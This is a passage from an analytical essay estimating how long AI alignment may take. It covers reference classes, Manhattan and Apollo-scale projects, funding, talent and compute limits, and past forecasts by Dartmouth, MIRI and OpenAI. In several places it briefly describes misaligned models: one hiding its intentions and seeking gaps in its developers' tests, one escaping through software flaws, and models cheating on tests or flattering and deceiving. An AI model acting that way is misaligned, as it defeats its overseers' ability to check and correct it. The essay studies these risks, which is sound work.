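| Problem | Time taken | Clear specification | Cheap feedback | Adversary | Room for retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | Half-life of 117 years; with AI, two fell after days or months of work | Yes | Yes, in Lean | No | Unlimited |
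| Steam power | 4, 71 or about 200 years | Partly | Yes, but sometimes through explosions | No | Yes, at some cost in lives |
| Proving a property of software | 20 person-years for seL4; much less human work with AI | Yes | Yes | Only within stated limits | Unlimited |
| Securing a whole system | Never finished | No | Partly, often after an attack | Yes | Usually |
| Aligning the next AI model | Months, repeated for each model | Partly | Mostly | Weak so far | Usually |
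| Aligning superintelligence | Unknown | No | Little | Yes, if training goes wrong | Perhaps none |

Work on the next model most resembles steam engineering, because developers can see many of its faults, fix them and try again. The comparison weakens as models get better at recognising tests.

Aligning a superintelligence is more like securing a whole system. Nobody has a full specification, and a misaligned model that hides its intentions would look for gaps in its developers' tests, as an attacker does. Developers may also not get the second chances that make imperfect security tolerable. In these respects, alignment looks harder than any of the other classes of problem.

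Alignment has one advantage over network security, since developers make the possible adversary themselves. They can decide how to train it, look inside it and run it thousands of times in situations they choose. A company can do none of this to the people attacking its network. If training gives a model the right aims, there is no attacker left to keep out, and people may be able to finish solving the problem. Forecasters who expect such training to work have some reason to reject security as a reference class, while those who doubt it should hesitate to put any date on success.

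AI could move parts of alignment into the faster reference classes. For example, researchers can already ask it to prove that the software around a model has no memory errors, which would close off some ways for the model to escape. But such a proof would not show what the model will do with the access its developers deliberately give it. A forecaster could split alignment into parts and choose a separate reference class for each. If all the parts are necessary, alignment will not be solved until the slowest one is, and that is currently likely to be one for which nobody can yet define success.

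## Would a project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo solve it?

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years, and the Apollo programme landed people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy committed the United States to it. People who think alignment gets too little effort often ask for something similar, but they mean different things by it. Olah used Apollo to illustrate a level of difficulty. Others want governments to spend as much money or hire as many people, and some want one organisation to direct the work, as General Leslie Groves directed the building of the bomb. Someone can accept one of these ideas without the others. A problem as hard as Apollo might be solved faster by a hundred independent groups than by one organisation, and a much easier problem could still deserve Apollo's budget if failure would be catastrophic.

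### How large the projects were

In late 1942 the atomic bomb existed only on paper. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) cites records showing that contractors employed 125,310 people on the project by June 1944. Because turnover was high, about half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. Most of them built or ran the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the explosive material. Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand contract workers.

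This makes the project a poor measure of research effort. Its peak workforce would have supplied about 375,000 person-years over three years. Los Alamos probably supplied fewer than 5,000 between its opening in 1943 and the first test in July 1945, though this leaves out the physicists in Chicago, Berkeley and elsewhere. Dearnaley's middle estimate of past work on AI safety is 10,000 researcher-years, so by that estimate alignment has already had more labour than Los Alamos. The other 98% of the project's workforce did jobs with no obvious counterpart in alignment, except perhaps building data centres.

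Apollo was larger. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960, and 36,000 staff at NASA itself a year later. NASA as a whole took 5.3% of the federal budget in 1965. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*

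The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) estimates that each project took about 0.4% of US GDP in its most expensive year. Manhattan's share of federal spending was 1% and Apollo's was 2.2%. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) calculates that the same share of today's GDP would be about $100 billion a year. A "Manhattan-scale" budget can therefore mean $100 billion in one year or $22 billion in total, which is the Manhattan Project's original cost in 2008 dollars.

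People have also suggested smaller projects as models. The table includes the Human Genome Project, CERN (the European particle physics laboratory) and ITER (an experimental fusion reactor in France). NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* describes the first. Staff numbers come from CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025* (2026) and the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2025* (2026), and ITER's cost comes from Table.Media's *ITER nuclear fusion reactor* (2023).

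| Project | People | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 at the peak | 1942–1946 | $2.2 billion ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) |
| Apollo | About 410,000 at the peak | 1960–1973 | $25.8 billion ($309 billion in 2025 dollars) |
| Human Genome Project | Thousands of researchers | 1990–2003 | About $3 billion |
| CERN | 2,575 staff and 12,639 outside users in 2025 | Permanent laboratory | Yearly budget |
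| ITER | 1,092 staff in 2025, not counting suppliers | 2006 to at least 2039 | At least €22 billion |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | Perhaps 5,000 | 11 months from the first reported case to US emergency authorisation | Up to $2 billion for new equipment, committed before the results were in |

The person who proposed these comparisons got the vaccine's staff number, a rough estimate, from ChatGPT. That person concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader replied that too small an effort would be much worse than too large a one. The same list ranged from Apollo to Newton's law of gravitation, which had a staff of one, so past successes do little to show how many people alignment needs.

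### Three proposals

Samuel Hammond proposed a US government project in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety. It would also build its own data centres, cut off from outside networks, and require companies to train their riskiest models there. Academics would get access to large models to study how they work.

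The plan's most distinctive feature is that the government would train models well beyond what companies could profitably build, including some it had reason to think were dangerous. Researchers could then study a kind of failure years before it appeared in a commercial product. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at up to $200 million and thought several billion dollars would be enough for the project. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a $5 billion budget, 25 times his upper estimate for GPT-4, would give researchers four or five years' notice.

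That lead has become far more expensive. Chessen and Martell wrote in 2025 that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Spending 25 times as much would cost $2.5 trillion, about eight times what Apollo cost. A government could still pay for experiments that companies neglect, but it could no longer expect to get several years ahead of them for a few billion dollars.

In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, van Merwijk (2022) describes an emergency project that starts late, when leading scientists and officials agree that AGI is months or years away and will probably be catastrophic without a special effort. The project has tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists, with many assistants. He asks what would already need to be in place when such a project started, without arguing that the project is likely or desirable.

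His first answer is research that makes the danger clearer, so that top scientists want to join and agree on what the problem is. His second is research that narrows the possible approaches until a large team can develop one quickly. Without this research, he doubted that even 40 highly motivated and well-funded top scientists could solve alignment in a few years. His argument gives people who expect a late surge of effort a reason to fund small research groups now.

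The third proposal, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, calls for an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers, and computing power to match the leading companies. Small teams would follow their own ideas. The institute would also hire leading researchers away from AI companies, in the hope of slowing dangerous work there. A company that can replace them would hardly slow down, so the case for the institute depends mostly on what its own staff could achieve.

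### Projects to build AI first

Many calls for a Manhattan Project have aims other than solving alignment. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell object that a secret, centralised project would lose public trust, concentrate power and encourage a race with China. They prefer something closer to Apollo, with public leadership, wide use of AI across society and heavy investment in safety research. But their programme would still try to build AGI and keep the United States ahead, so it could succeed without solving alignment.

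Hammond's plan is harder to classify because its purpose is safety, but it would produce some of the world's most powerful models. A government that owned them would be tempted to use them. Whether it remained an alignment project would depend on who controlled the models and whether the safety researchers could stop a training run.

### Why the originals worked

Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, credit the bomb project's success to several unusual conditions. By 1942 physicists had been studying the atom for about half a century and understood the principles of fission. The goal was clear, and after the first test everyone on the project knew they had reached it. Scientists fleeing Europe had brought much of the world's expertise to the United States, funding was almost unlimited, and everyone feared Germany would build a bomb first.

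A reader of van Merwijk's post explained how much the physicists could calculate in advance. For a uranium bomb there were two main unknowns: the amount of uranium-235 it needed, *M*, and the rate at which plants could separate it from ordinary uranium, *r*. The time needed was then

*T* = *M*/*r*.

Early estimates of *M*, the amount of separated uranium a bomb needed, varied tenfold, so the projected time ranged from one year to ten. After experiments settled the amount, the best-understood separation method implied about three years. The project also pursued plutonium as a gamble on saving time, but plutonium required a new bomb design because simply joining two pieces would not work. The uranium design was so well understood that nobody tested it before using it on Hiroshima. No one can calculate the time needed for alignment this way, because there is no agreed quantity to replace *M*.

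The successful projects could also divide their work. The Manhattan Project made two bomb materials at separate sites, and NASA spent 80 to 90% of its budget on contracts with companies and universities. Pfizer developed four vaccine candidates at once and ordered supplies before it had clinical data. No mRNA product had reached the market before, but the basic technology existed and a clinical trial could show whether a vaccine worked.

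Sequencing a genome is even easier to divide, and 20 centres in six countries shared the work. They spent the early years improving their methods. The yearly US budget grew from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, according to US Department of Energy figures. The project finished two years early with 92% of the genome sequenced, and other researchers filled in the rest in 2022. Biologists could use an incomplete genome, but a method that aligned a superintelligence in 92% of situations might be useless.

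Federal energy research suggests that a large budget may not be enough without a clear goal. From 1975 to 1980 it received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, as much as Apollo's yearly average, but it is generally considered less successful. The Congressional Research Service notes that it had several goals, which sometimes conflicted, and that it depended on private buyers wanting the results. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because oil prices fell in the 1980s and governments lost interest. But an alignment project would also depend on others to use its results. NASA flew its own rockets, whereas an alignment project would have to persuade or force AI companies to adopt its methods, even if those methods made their products slower or more expensive.

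Clear goals and plenty of money are not enough either. ITER is an international fusion project with a fairly well-defined engineering task. Its partners estimated its construction cost at €5.2 billion in 2006 and about €16 billion in 2010, when IEEE Spectrum reported that they expected to finish in 2019. In 2024 the ITER Organization proposed moving the start of operation with its full fusion fuel from 2035 to 2039. It blamed late deliveries, poor quality, problems with the regulator, COVID and unrealistic plans. Some of the same troubles could easily affect an alignment project run by several governments.

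### When would alignment be ready?

MIRI researchers have described progress on hard problems as moving from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. For example, philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone can learn what causes what. In the late twentieth century, Judea Pearl and others turned part of that question into mathematics, which let programmers write software to look for causes in data. On this account, a large project is most useful at the engineering stage, when people agree on what to build and can see whether it works.

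Some parts of alignment are closer to engineering than others. Making the next model cheat less on programming tests is already engineering, and more staff could find and fix more faults. Scalable oversight is partly engineering, since researchers can measure how well it works on today's models, but not yet on a system cleverer than they are. The questions Wentworth and Soares consider central, such as what it means for an AI to have a goal, are still closer to philosophy. A government that hired 10,000 people tomorrow would probably assign most of them to the engineering problems, where managers could give them something to do.

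The middle stage looks different now than it did when MIRI proposed this path, because AI can prove some famous conjectures within days or months. A few people working out which theorem to prove could contribute more than thousands working on the proof.

Theory does not always come first, however, since steam engines came before thermodynamics. Martin and Halina warned in 2019 that a crash programme in AI would be risky because nobody understood the principles of intelligence, yet companies have since spent enormous sums and built very capable systems without understanding those principles. This was possible because they could quickly measure whether each change made a model better at its tasks. Alignment researchers may be able to skip the theory too, wherever they can tell as reliably whether a change made a model safer. A funder deciding when to scale up might do well to check whether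 independent teams examining the same model agree on whether a method worked.

### What the money could buy

The logarithmic model gives a rough idea of how much a larger workforce could help. In the earlier example, where 10,000 researcher-years of work had already failed to solve the problem, a thousand researchers had a 10% chance of success over ten years. A workforce as large as Manhattan's at its peak would have a 53% chance in three years, and one as large as Apollo's would have an 87% chance in ten.

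These chances hold only if everyone on the project does useful research, including the bricklayers at Hanford. If only 2% did, as at Los Alamos, the chance for a Manhattan-scale project would fall from 53% to 8%. The model also leaves out serial time, which extra staff cannot shorten.

Money can pay for experiments that might suggest missing ideas, even if, as the usual objection goes, it can't buy the ideas themselves. Hammond gives the example of training models that are easier to understand but less efficient, which companies had little reason to fund at large scale. He also wants researchers to train harmful models on purpose and study them under tight security. Proposals like these are stronger than a general call for more staff because they identify something that researchers need and can't currently afford.

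### The risk of making things worse

Soares's worry about work that brings AGI closer applies fully to a government that trains models beyond the commercial frontier. What the government learns could spread to companies, and a model could be dangerous even before its release. Hammond admits that the project might produce a superintelligence directly, but he would rather find that out under controlled conditions. He argues that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, people are either doomed anyway or will get solid evidence for shutting everything down.

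That leaves out the possibility that people are not doomed but need more time, in which case reaching superintelligence sooner could kill them. It also assumes that a large project would stop if the evidence showed that it should. Manhattan Project scientists had joined largely because they feared a German bomb. Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942, but when this became known at Los Alamos in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over it, and the project went on to finish the bomb. Anyone who wants a state project to produce evidence for a shutdown should therefore settle in advance what evidence would count and who would have the power to act on it.

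### Secrecy and central control

Secrecy irritated the scientists on the bomb project, but Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that it also let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Congressional leaders gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding without knowing what the money was for, and the cost grew to about 15 times the first estimate. That would be hard to repeat in peacetime. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after its cost had reached $12 billion.

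Secrecy would also make it harder to find mistakes. Manhattan's scientists could test their work by exploding a bomb, but an alignment team might trust a method that had only taught its models to pass the tests. Outsiders would be more likely to notice this, and they would need to see the evidence before they could reasonably trust the result. The more open projects show that large organisations can allow such scrutiny. Genome researchers published their draft data shortly after producing it. NASA's leaders generally welcomed competition and disagreement because they thought it produced better plans, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*.

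Some people doubt that alignment needs a central project. They point to open-source software and academic machine learning, where scattered groups build on each other's work without anyone directing them. A critic replied that most of the real progress in AI comes from organised teams in laboratories. Both may be right about different kinds of work. Training a very large model takes a coordinated team and a lot of money. Researchers can try many unrelated theories of alignment without either, and a single director might choose the wrong theory and commit everyone to it.

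CERN combines the two arrangements. A few thousand staff run machines that no university could afford, and more than 12,000 outside users bring their own experiments and questions. An alignment project could provide large models and computing power to outside researchers in the same way, as Hammond's test facilities for academics would on a smaller scale. It would face a security problem that CERN does not, because anyone who steals a dangerous model can run it elsewhere. Researchers could work on the models inside a guarded facility and publish any methods and results that would not help people build more dangerous AI.

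## What limits alignment research today?

An alignment project with as many workers as the Apollo program would be hundreds of times larger than the entire current field. The most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, the same author estimated 300 and 100.

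The growth rate is uncertain. A curve fitted to the size of the technical group grows by 21% a year, which would mean about 730 people in 2026. That rate may be too low, because the author assumed every organisation had its current number of staff from the year it opened, which inflates the counts for early years. But the apparent doubling since 2022 may overstate growth, because the newer count covers more organisations. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2026.

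### Who counts as a safety researcher?

The author used staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research to guess how many people at each organisation worked full time on safety. The guesses include 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A looser count of safety roles gives about 200 at OpenAI alone. One commenter noticed that each new count included people missing from earlier ones, and suggested that the true total was 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

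Wider definitions give much larger numbers. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including staff at large companies and universities. Conference papers also suggest a larger field. An automated count of safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences found 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, with the last 2026 conference still to come. Fewer than one in six of the 2026 papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder.

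Very few people work on alignment under a strict definition of the field. The 2025 count lists only eight people at active organisations devoted to agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and what it means for them to have goals. It leaves out some independent researchers, but someone who shares Wentworth's view of what matters would probably still count dozens of relevant researchers rather than hundreds.

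These differences in definition affect estimates of the remaining time less than one might expect. A wider definition raises both past and present effort, and under logarithmic returns only the ratio between them matters. The differences matter more to someone who thinks most of the field's growth has gone to the wrong problems, because on that view relevant effort may hardly be growing.

### Money

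A resource limits a field if more of it alone would speed up the work. If money were the main limit on alignment research, funders would be spending all they had and still turning down projects they wanted to support.

Funding has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from $570 million in 2025. Both totals count some grants twice and include work other than alignment.

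Funders say they lack the staff to give their money away. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that this money would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year.

A reader objected that five established organisations could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some such groups were waiting for someone to review them, others wanted a wider range of funders, and others could do some good with the money but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The last reason suggests money is still somewhat scarce, because a funder with more than it could use would lower its standard.

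Rejected applications are harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project with companies, charities and other governments. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the programme received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60, with £27 million available. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak. The programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, so good applicants may not get a second chance there.

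Small projects can go without money even when the field as a whole has plenty. In one small grant round, Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but the $1 million available paid for only 33 projects. Funding the other 58 endorsed projects at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit that year.

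### People

Alignment has open jobs and a great many applicants, which suggests that a particular kind of researcher is scarce. If researchers in general were scarce, few people would apply.

One survey of research fellowships, the usual way into the field, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete them in 2026, more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 count. Yet MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, found that organisations lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, so they mainly hired people who needed little supervision. MATS based this on interviews with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, not on a statistical survey, and it has a stake in training researchers. Its finding is nevertheless consistent with the glut of junior applicants.

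*Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued that the field most lacked people able to lead research. When one such person joined MIRI, it hired five others at once despite a long hiring freeze. Redwood Research, another alignment group, had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. Funding has multiplied since then, but employers still describe the same shortage.

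An example shows why hiring more juniors may help so little. Suppose a field has *L* leads and *J* juniors. Each lead does one unit of useful work a year and can supervise four juniors. A supervised junior also does one unit, but an unsupervised one does only a tenth of a unit, perhaps because of avoidable mistakes. The field's yearly output is then

*L* + min(*J*, 4*L*) + 0.1 × max(*J* − 4*L*, 0).

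With 100 leads and 400 juniors, output is 500 units. Doubling the juniors to 800 raises output to only 540, so 80% more staff produce 8% more work. Ten more leads would then add 46 units, more than the 400 extra juniors did.

The field can train juniors to become leads, but this takes years and uses existing leads' time. Money spent on training therefore adds parallel work only after a delay. Coefficient Giving says organisations also need calendar time to hire and plan, and gives this as a reason to fund them now instead of in two years.

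### Ideas

A field with money and capable researchers could still make little progress if it were short of ideas, because most of the researchers would be extending approaches that could not solve the central problem. When alignment had only about 150 technical researchers, one critic complained that a great many new groups had appeared but almost no new research agendas. Newcomers needed guidance, so they tended to continue their mentors' work. If this is right, adding mentors could increase the amount of research without leading to new approaches.

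In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, by contrast, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that alignment is missing one clever idea. He thinks researchers need ways to use more computing power to make models more honest, better at following instructions and easier to monitor, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments. Nobody can use computing power this way until someone finds a method that works, but experiments are good at producing this kind of discovery.

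Ideas for fixing faults that researchers can already measure seem fairly plentiful. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had automated researchers try to reduce faults such as flattery and deception in small models. The 30 runs that started from an experienced human's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the automated researchers chose their own direction. The experiment had benchmarks to show which ideas worked, so it provides little evidence about problems where nobody knows what to measure, which are the ones Wentworth and Soares have in mind.

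Funders are trying to bring new ideas into alignment research by supporting people from other fields. The Alignment Project gave grants to economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, and Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It is too early to tell whether these newcomers will find research directions that alignment researchers have missed.

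### Computing power

Some researchers have experiments ready but lack the computing power to run them. How common this is depends on the experiment. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues gave each method about 30 minutes of training on one high-end chip, which many universities could afford. Academics can often show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), but testing it on a much larger one usually requires help from someone with a bigger budget.

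An older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers in general were limited more by talent than by computing power when choosing projects. Recent grants suggest that computing power now matters more for alignment. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to ask for larger computing budgets. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment laboratory. NeuronFeed reports that $52 million of this depends on hiring targets and computing needs. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents.

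Safety teams at large laboratories may not get enough computing power, because they compete for it with teams building products. OpenAI did not deliver the 20% of computing power it promised its alignment team in 2023, and *AI safety has 12 months left* claims that researchers are leaving the largest laboratories because they cannot get enough for their own research directions. That claim is weak evidence about safety teams, since it concerns researchers at these companies in general.

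### Access to the most advanced models

Even researchers with enough money and computers can't run an experiment if it needs a model that only its developer has. Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, and grants from the Alignment Project can include credits for this. But researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or change its training need its weights, which are the learned values of its parameters. They may also need versions saved partway through training and details of the training data.

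Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose weights anyone can download. They also tested whether an AI researcher could align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, saved before most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Only Anthropic could have supplied that version. One of the three authors was from the University of California, Berkeley, and another was on an Anthropic fellowship, so outsiders can sometimes do this work by temporarily joining a company.

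Some work is hard to do outside large laboratories. Engineers there have to make a model safer without making it worse at programming, factual accuracy or following instructions, and MATS Research concluded that people could not study this elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, which puts it in a much better position than most universities.

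It is hard to measure how much research the lack of access to frontier models prevents. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that companies and outside testers report inconsistently on the access testers receive. It proposes standard levels of access, covering what testers can do with a model, what they learn about it and how long they have to test it. Clearer reports would at least show which tests outsiders could not have run.

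### How the limit changes the estimate

Suppose solving alignment would take another 20 years at the present pace, in stages that must be done in order. The table shows how long it would take with much more money, depending on what is scarce. The numbers are illustrative.

| What is scarce | What more money does | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Makes experiments five times faster, but they account for only 5 of the 20 years | 16 |
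| Research leads | Doubles the pace, but only after five years of training | 12.5 |
| Computing power | Makes experiments five times faster, and they account for 15 of the 20 years | 8 |
| Access to models | Nothing, until companies agree to share them | 20 |

Wentworth and Soares would expect something like the first row. Barak's view is closer to the third, where the same spending saves three times as many years. Estimating how much a larger budget would help therefore requires settling part of the argument about what kind of problem alignment is.

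In practice, the limits change as people relax them. If a grant pays for ten times as many computers, the next delay may come from a lack of people who can design good experiments. The table also treats the field as one project, but a theorist may need only a new idea while another team needs only a larger cluster of chips.

### What cheap AI labour would change

AI systems working as researchers could fairly quickly end the shortage of junior labour. Those used by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for human researchers, and proposed 1,601 methods. Training took half an hour of chip time per method, or about 800 hours in total. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each trial needed three days on one chip, the same number of trials would take 144 times as much chip time. The research would also take longer, because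 a single trial would exceed the 48 hours each AI researcher had.

People would also have far more to check. The AI researchers wrote a short paper on each method because there were too many methods for people to inspect by rerunning them. At two hours per paper, one person would need about 3,200 hours to read them all, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. This experiment relied mostly on benchmarks to check the methods.

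Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that no benchmark can settle the most important judgements, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will do so when it has real power. AIs doing alignment research could get these judgements wrong without people noticing, even if the AIs are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

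More research may not help if it all shares the same flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of wrongly finding a dangerous model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. If their errors all come from one shared assumption, it is still 30%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more of their errors than human researchers do, because many of the AIs will be copies of the same model.

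Good supervisors would therefore become more valuable. Employers told MATS Research that experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that organisations' capacity to do this work, rather than the intelligence of AI, is the main limit on automated alignment research. It rejects the idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months once AI is capable enough.

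Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, now leads Resolution, which plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory. A computer could check the proofs, but choosing the right theorems to prove would take senior researchers, whom the field is already short of.

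## How have earlier estimates turned out?

AI researchers have been setting targets for hard problems since 1955, so some are old enough to check. Most are goals, deadlines or funding proposals, and very few are forecasts of how long a problem would take. People retelling two of the most famous greatly exaggerate what the researchers promised.

### Dartmouth and the Summer Vision Project

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a "2 month, 10 man study", or about 1.7 researcher-years. They wanted to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve. They predicted that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems". They also conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of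 intelligence. They put no date on that, although the usual story is that they thought they could build a thinking machine in one summer.

McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that the Dartmouth summer was a disappointment. The Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 the organisers wanted, and by the time it paid, most of the scientists had other plans. Some never came, and nearly all the others made short visits that did not all overlap and mostly carried on with their own work. McCarthy did trace some later advances to the meeting, including a geometry theorem prover finished at IBM by 1959 and his own programming language Lisp, begun in 1958. Either could generously be counted as the promised advance, two or three years late, though a stricter judge would say that nobody tested the prediction, because ten people never worked together for two months.

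The proposal's bolder claim was that the main obstacle to AI was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of existing machines, not the machines' lack of capacity. Later progress depended heavily on far faster computers. Current claims about what limits alignment research could be wrong in the same way.

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set the goal of "the construction of a significant part of a visual system". This was narrower than the goal in the story that a professor at MIT asked some undergraduates to solve computer vision over the summer of 1966. In July the programs were to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. The plan was then to extend them in August to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and later to tools and cups.

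Turk (2016) recalls in *50 years of computer vision* that Marvin Minsky, who co-led the MIT group, told a class that the researchers had not been so naive. Minsky said they had put an undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, in charge to get a fresh perspective. The goals for August were nevertheless ambitious. Three years later, *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described work on vision in detail.

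Exaggerated accounts of earlier estimates matter if someone uses them to correct a new estimate. For example, someone who believes the Dartmouth group promised human-level AI in two months, and that it took 70 years, will conclude that AI researchers underestimate by a factor of 420, a number the group's proposal doesn't support.

### Ten years to a self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's first plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), included budgets and a target date. It aimed to build, by 2010 or preferably 2005, a "seed AI", a program that would keep redesigning itself until it was more intelligent than people. The 2010 date was his guess at the deadline for finishing before weapons based on nanotechnology could destroy humanity, and he did not present it as the most likely date.

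He expected to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. He warned that even the orders of magnitude in his budget were guesses:

| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to achieve |
|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Full-time development teams and paid writers, with steady progress if there was no deadline |
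| $100 million to $1 billion or more | A self-improving AI, perhaps before the deadline |

In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and he soon decided that the job was smaller than he had thought. In *What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he wrote that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. When a reader asked to see the project plan, he answered that he had not yet written down a design, raised money or hired anyone. Another message in the same source gave a range of dates up to 2020 and called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date.

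The plan also left out almost all of what people now call alignment. It assumed that the AI would become intelligent enough to decide for itself what to do next. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. He later disowned everything he had written in 2001 or earlier. The missed date is therefore poor evidence about how long alignment takes, but it shows how an estimate can fail because the forecaster has not yet noticed most of the work.

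As the institute learned more about the problem, it stopped giving dates. In 2003 it cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for the project. Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff and found that it spent about $500,000 a year and was still laying the groundwork. One of its main questions was how an AI could keep rewriting its own code without changing its goal. The staff thought that building a "Friendly AI" (one that was safe and good for people) could cost several million dollars a year once they had the theory and the right team, but they did not say when they would have them.

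A year later, *Building toward a Friendly AI team* warned that the number of suitable people on Earth might be close to zero, and that the institute would have to find and train very talented young mathematicians. The post gave no team size, budget or date, though one reader estimated that recruits straight from school would need five to ten years before they could do basic research.

The institute took the name MIRI in 2013 and concentrated on the mathematics of Friendly AI. In 2020 it said that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By 2024 it thought alignment research very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction (Malo, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* lists alignment papers among the results of earlier donations, and governance work and a book among those of more recent ones.

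In about two decades, MIRI went from a ten-year plan to expecting that the field would run out of time. Each closer look at the problem seems to have revealed more work. But MIRI was small and pursued a narrow range of ideas, so its failures are weaker evidence about approaches it never tried.

### OpenAI's four years

OpenAI's Superalignment team had until July 2027 to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It lasted less than a year.

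In the interview with Filan, Leike said he chose four years because he wanted a goal that was very ambitious but still felt achievable, and that would produce something useful even if AI progressed quickly. The figure was therefore a judgement partly about the work and partly about how soon people might need the result. He did not derive it from a list of tasks and how long each would take.

He did give some milestones. After two years, the team should know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, and most of the remaining work should be engineering. After three years, it should have nearly finished building that researcher, provided that AI models were capable enough by then. That would leave a year to use it to work on aligning superintelligence. If capabilities arrived late, the project would take longer but be less urgent. If capabilities arrived on time but the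 research was late, OpenAI would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal, and then either find more time or change its approach.

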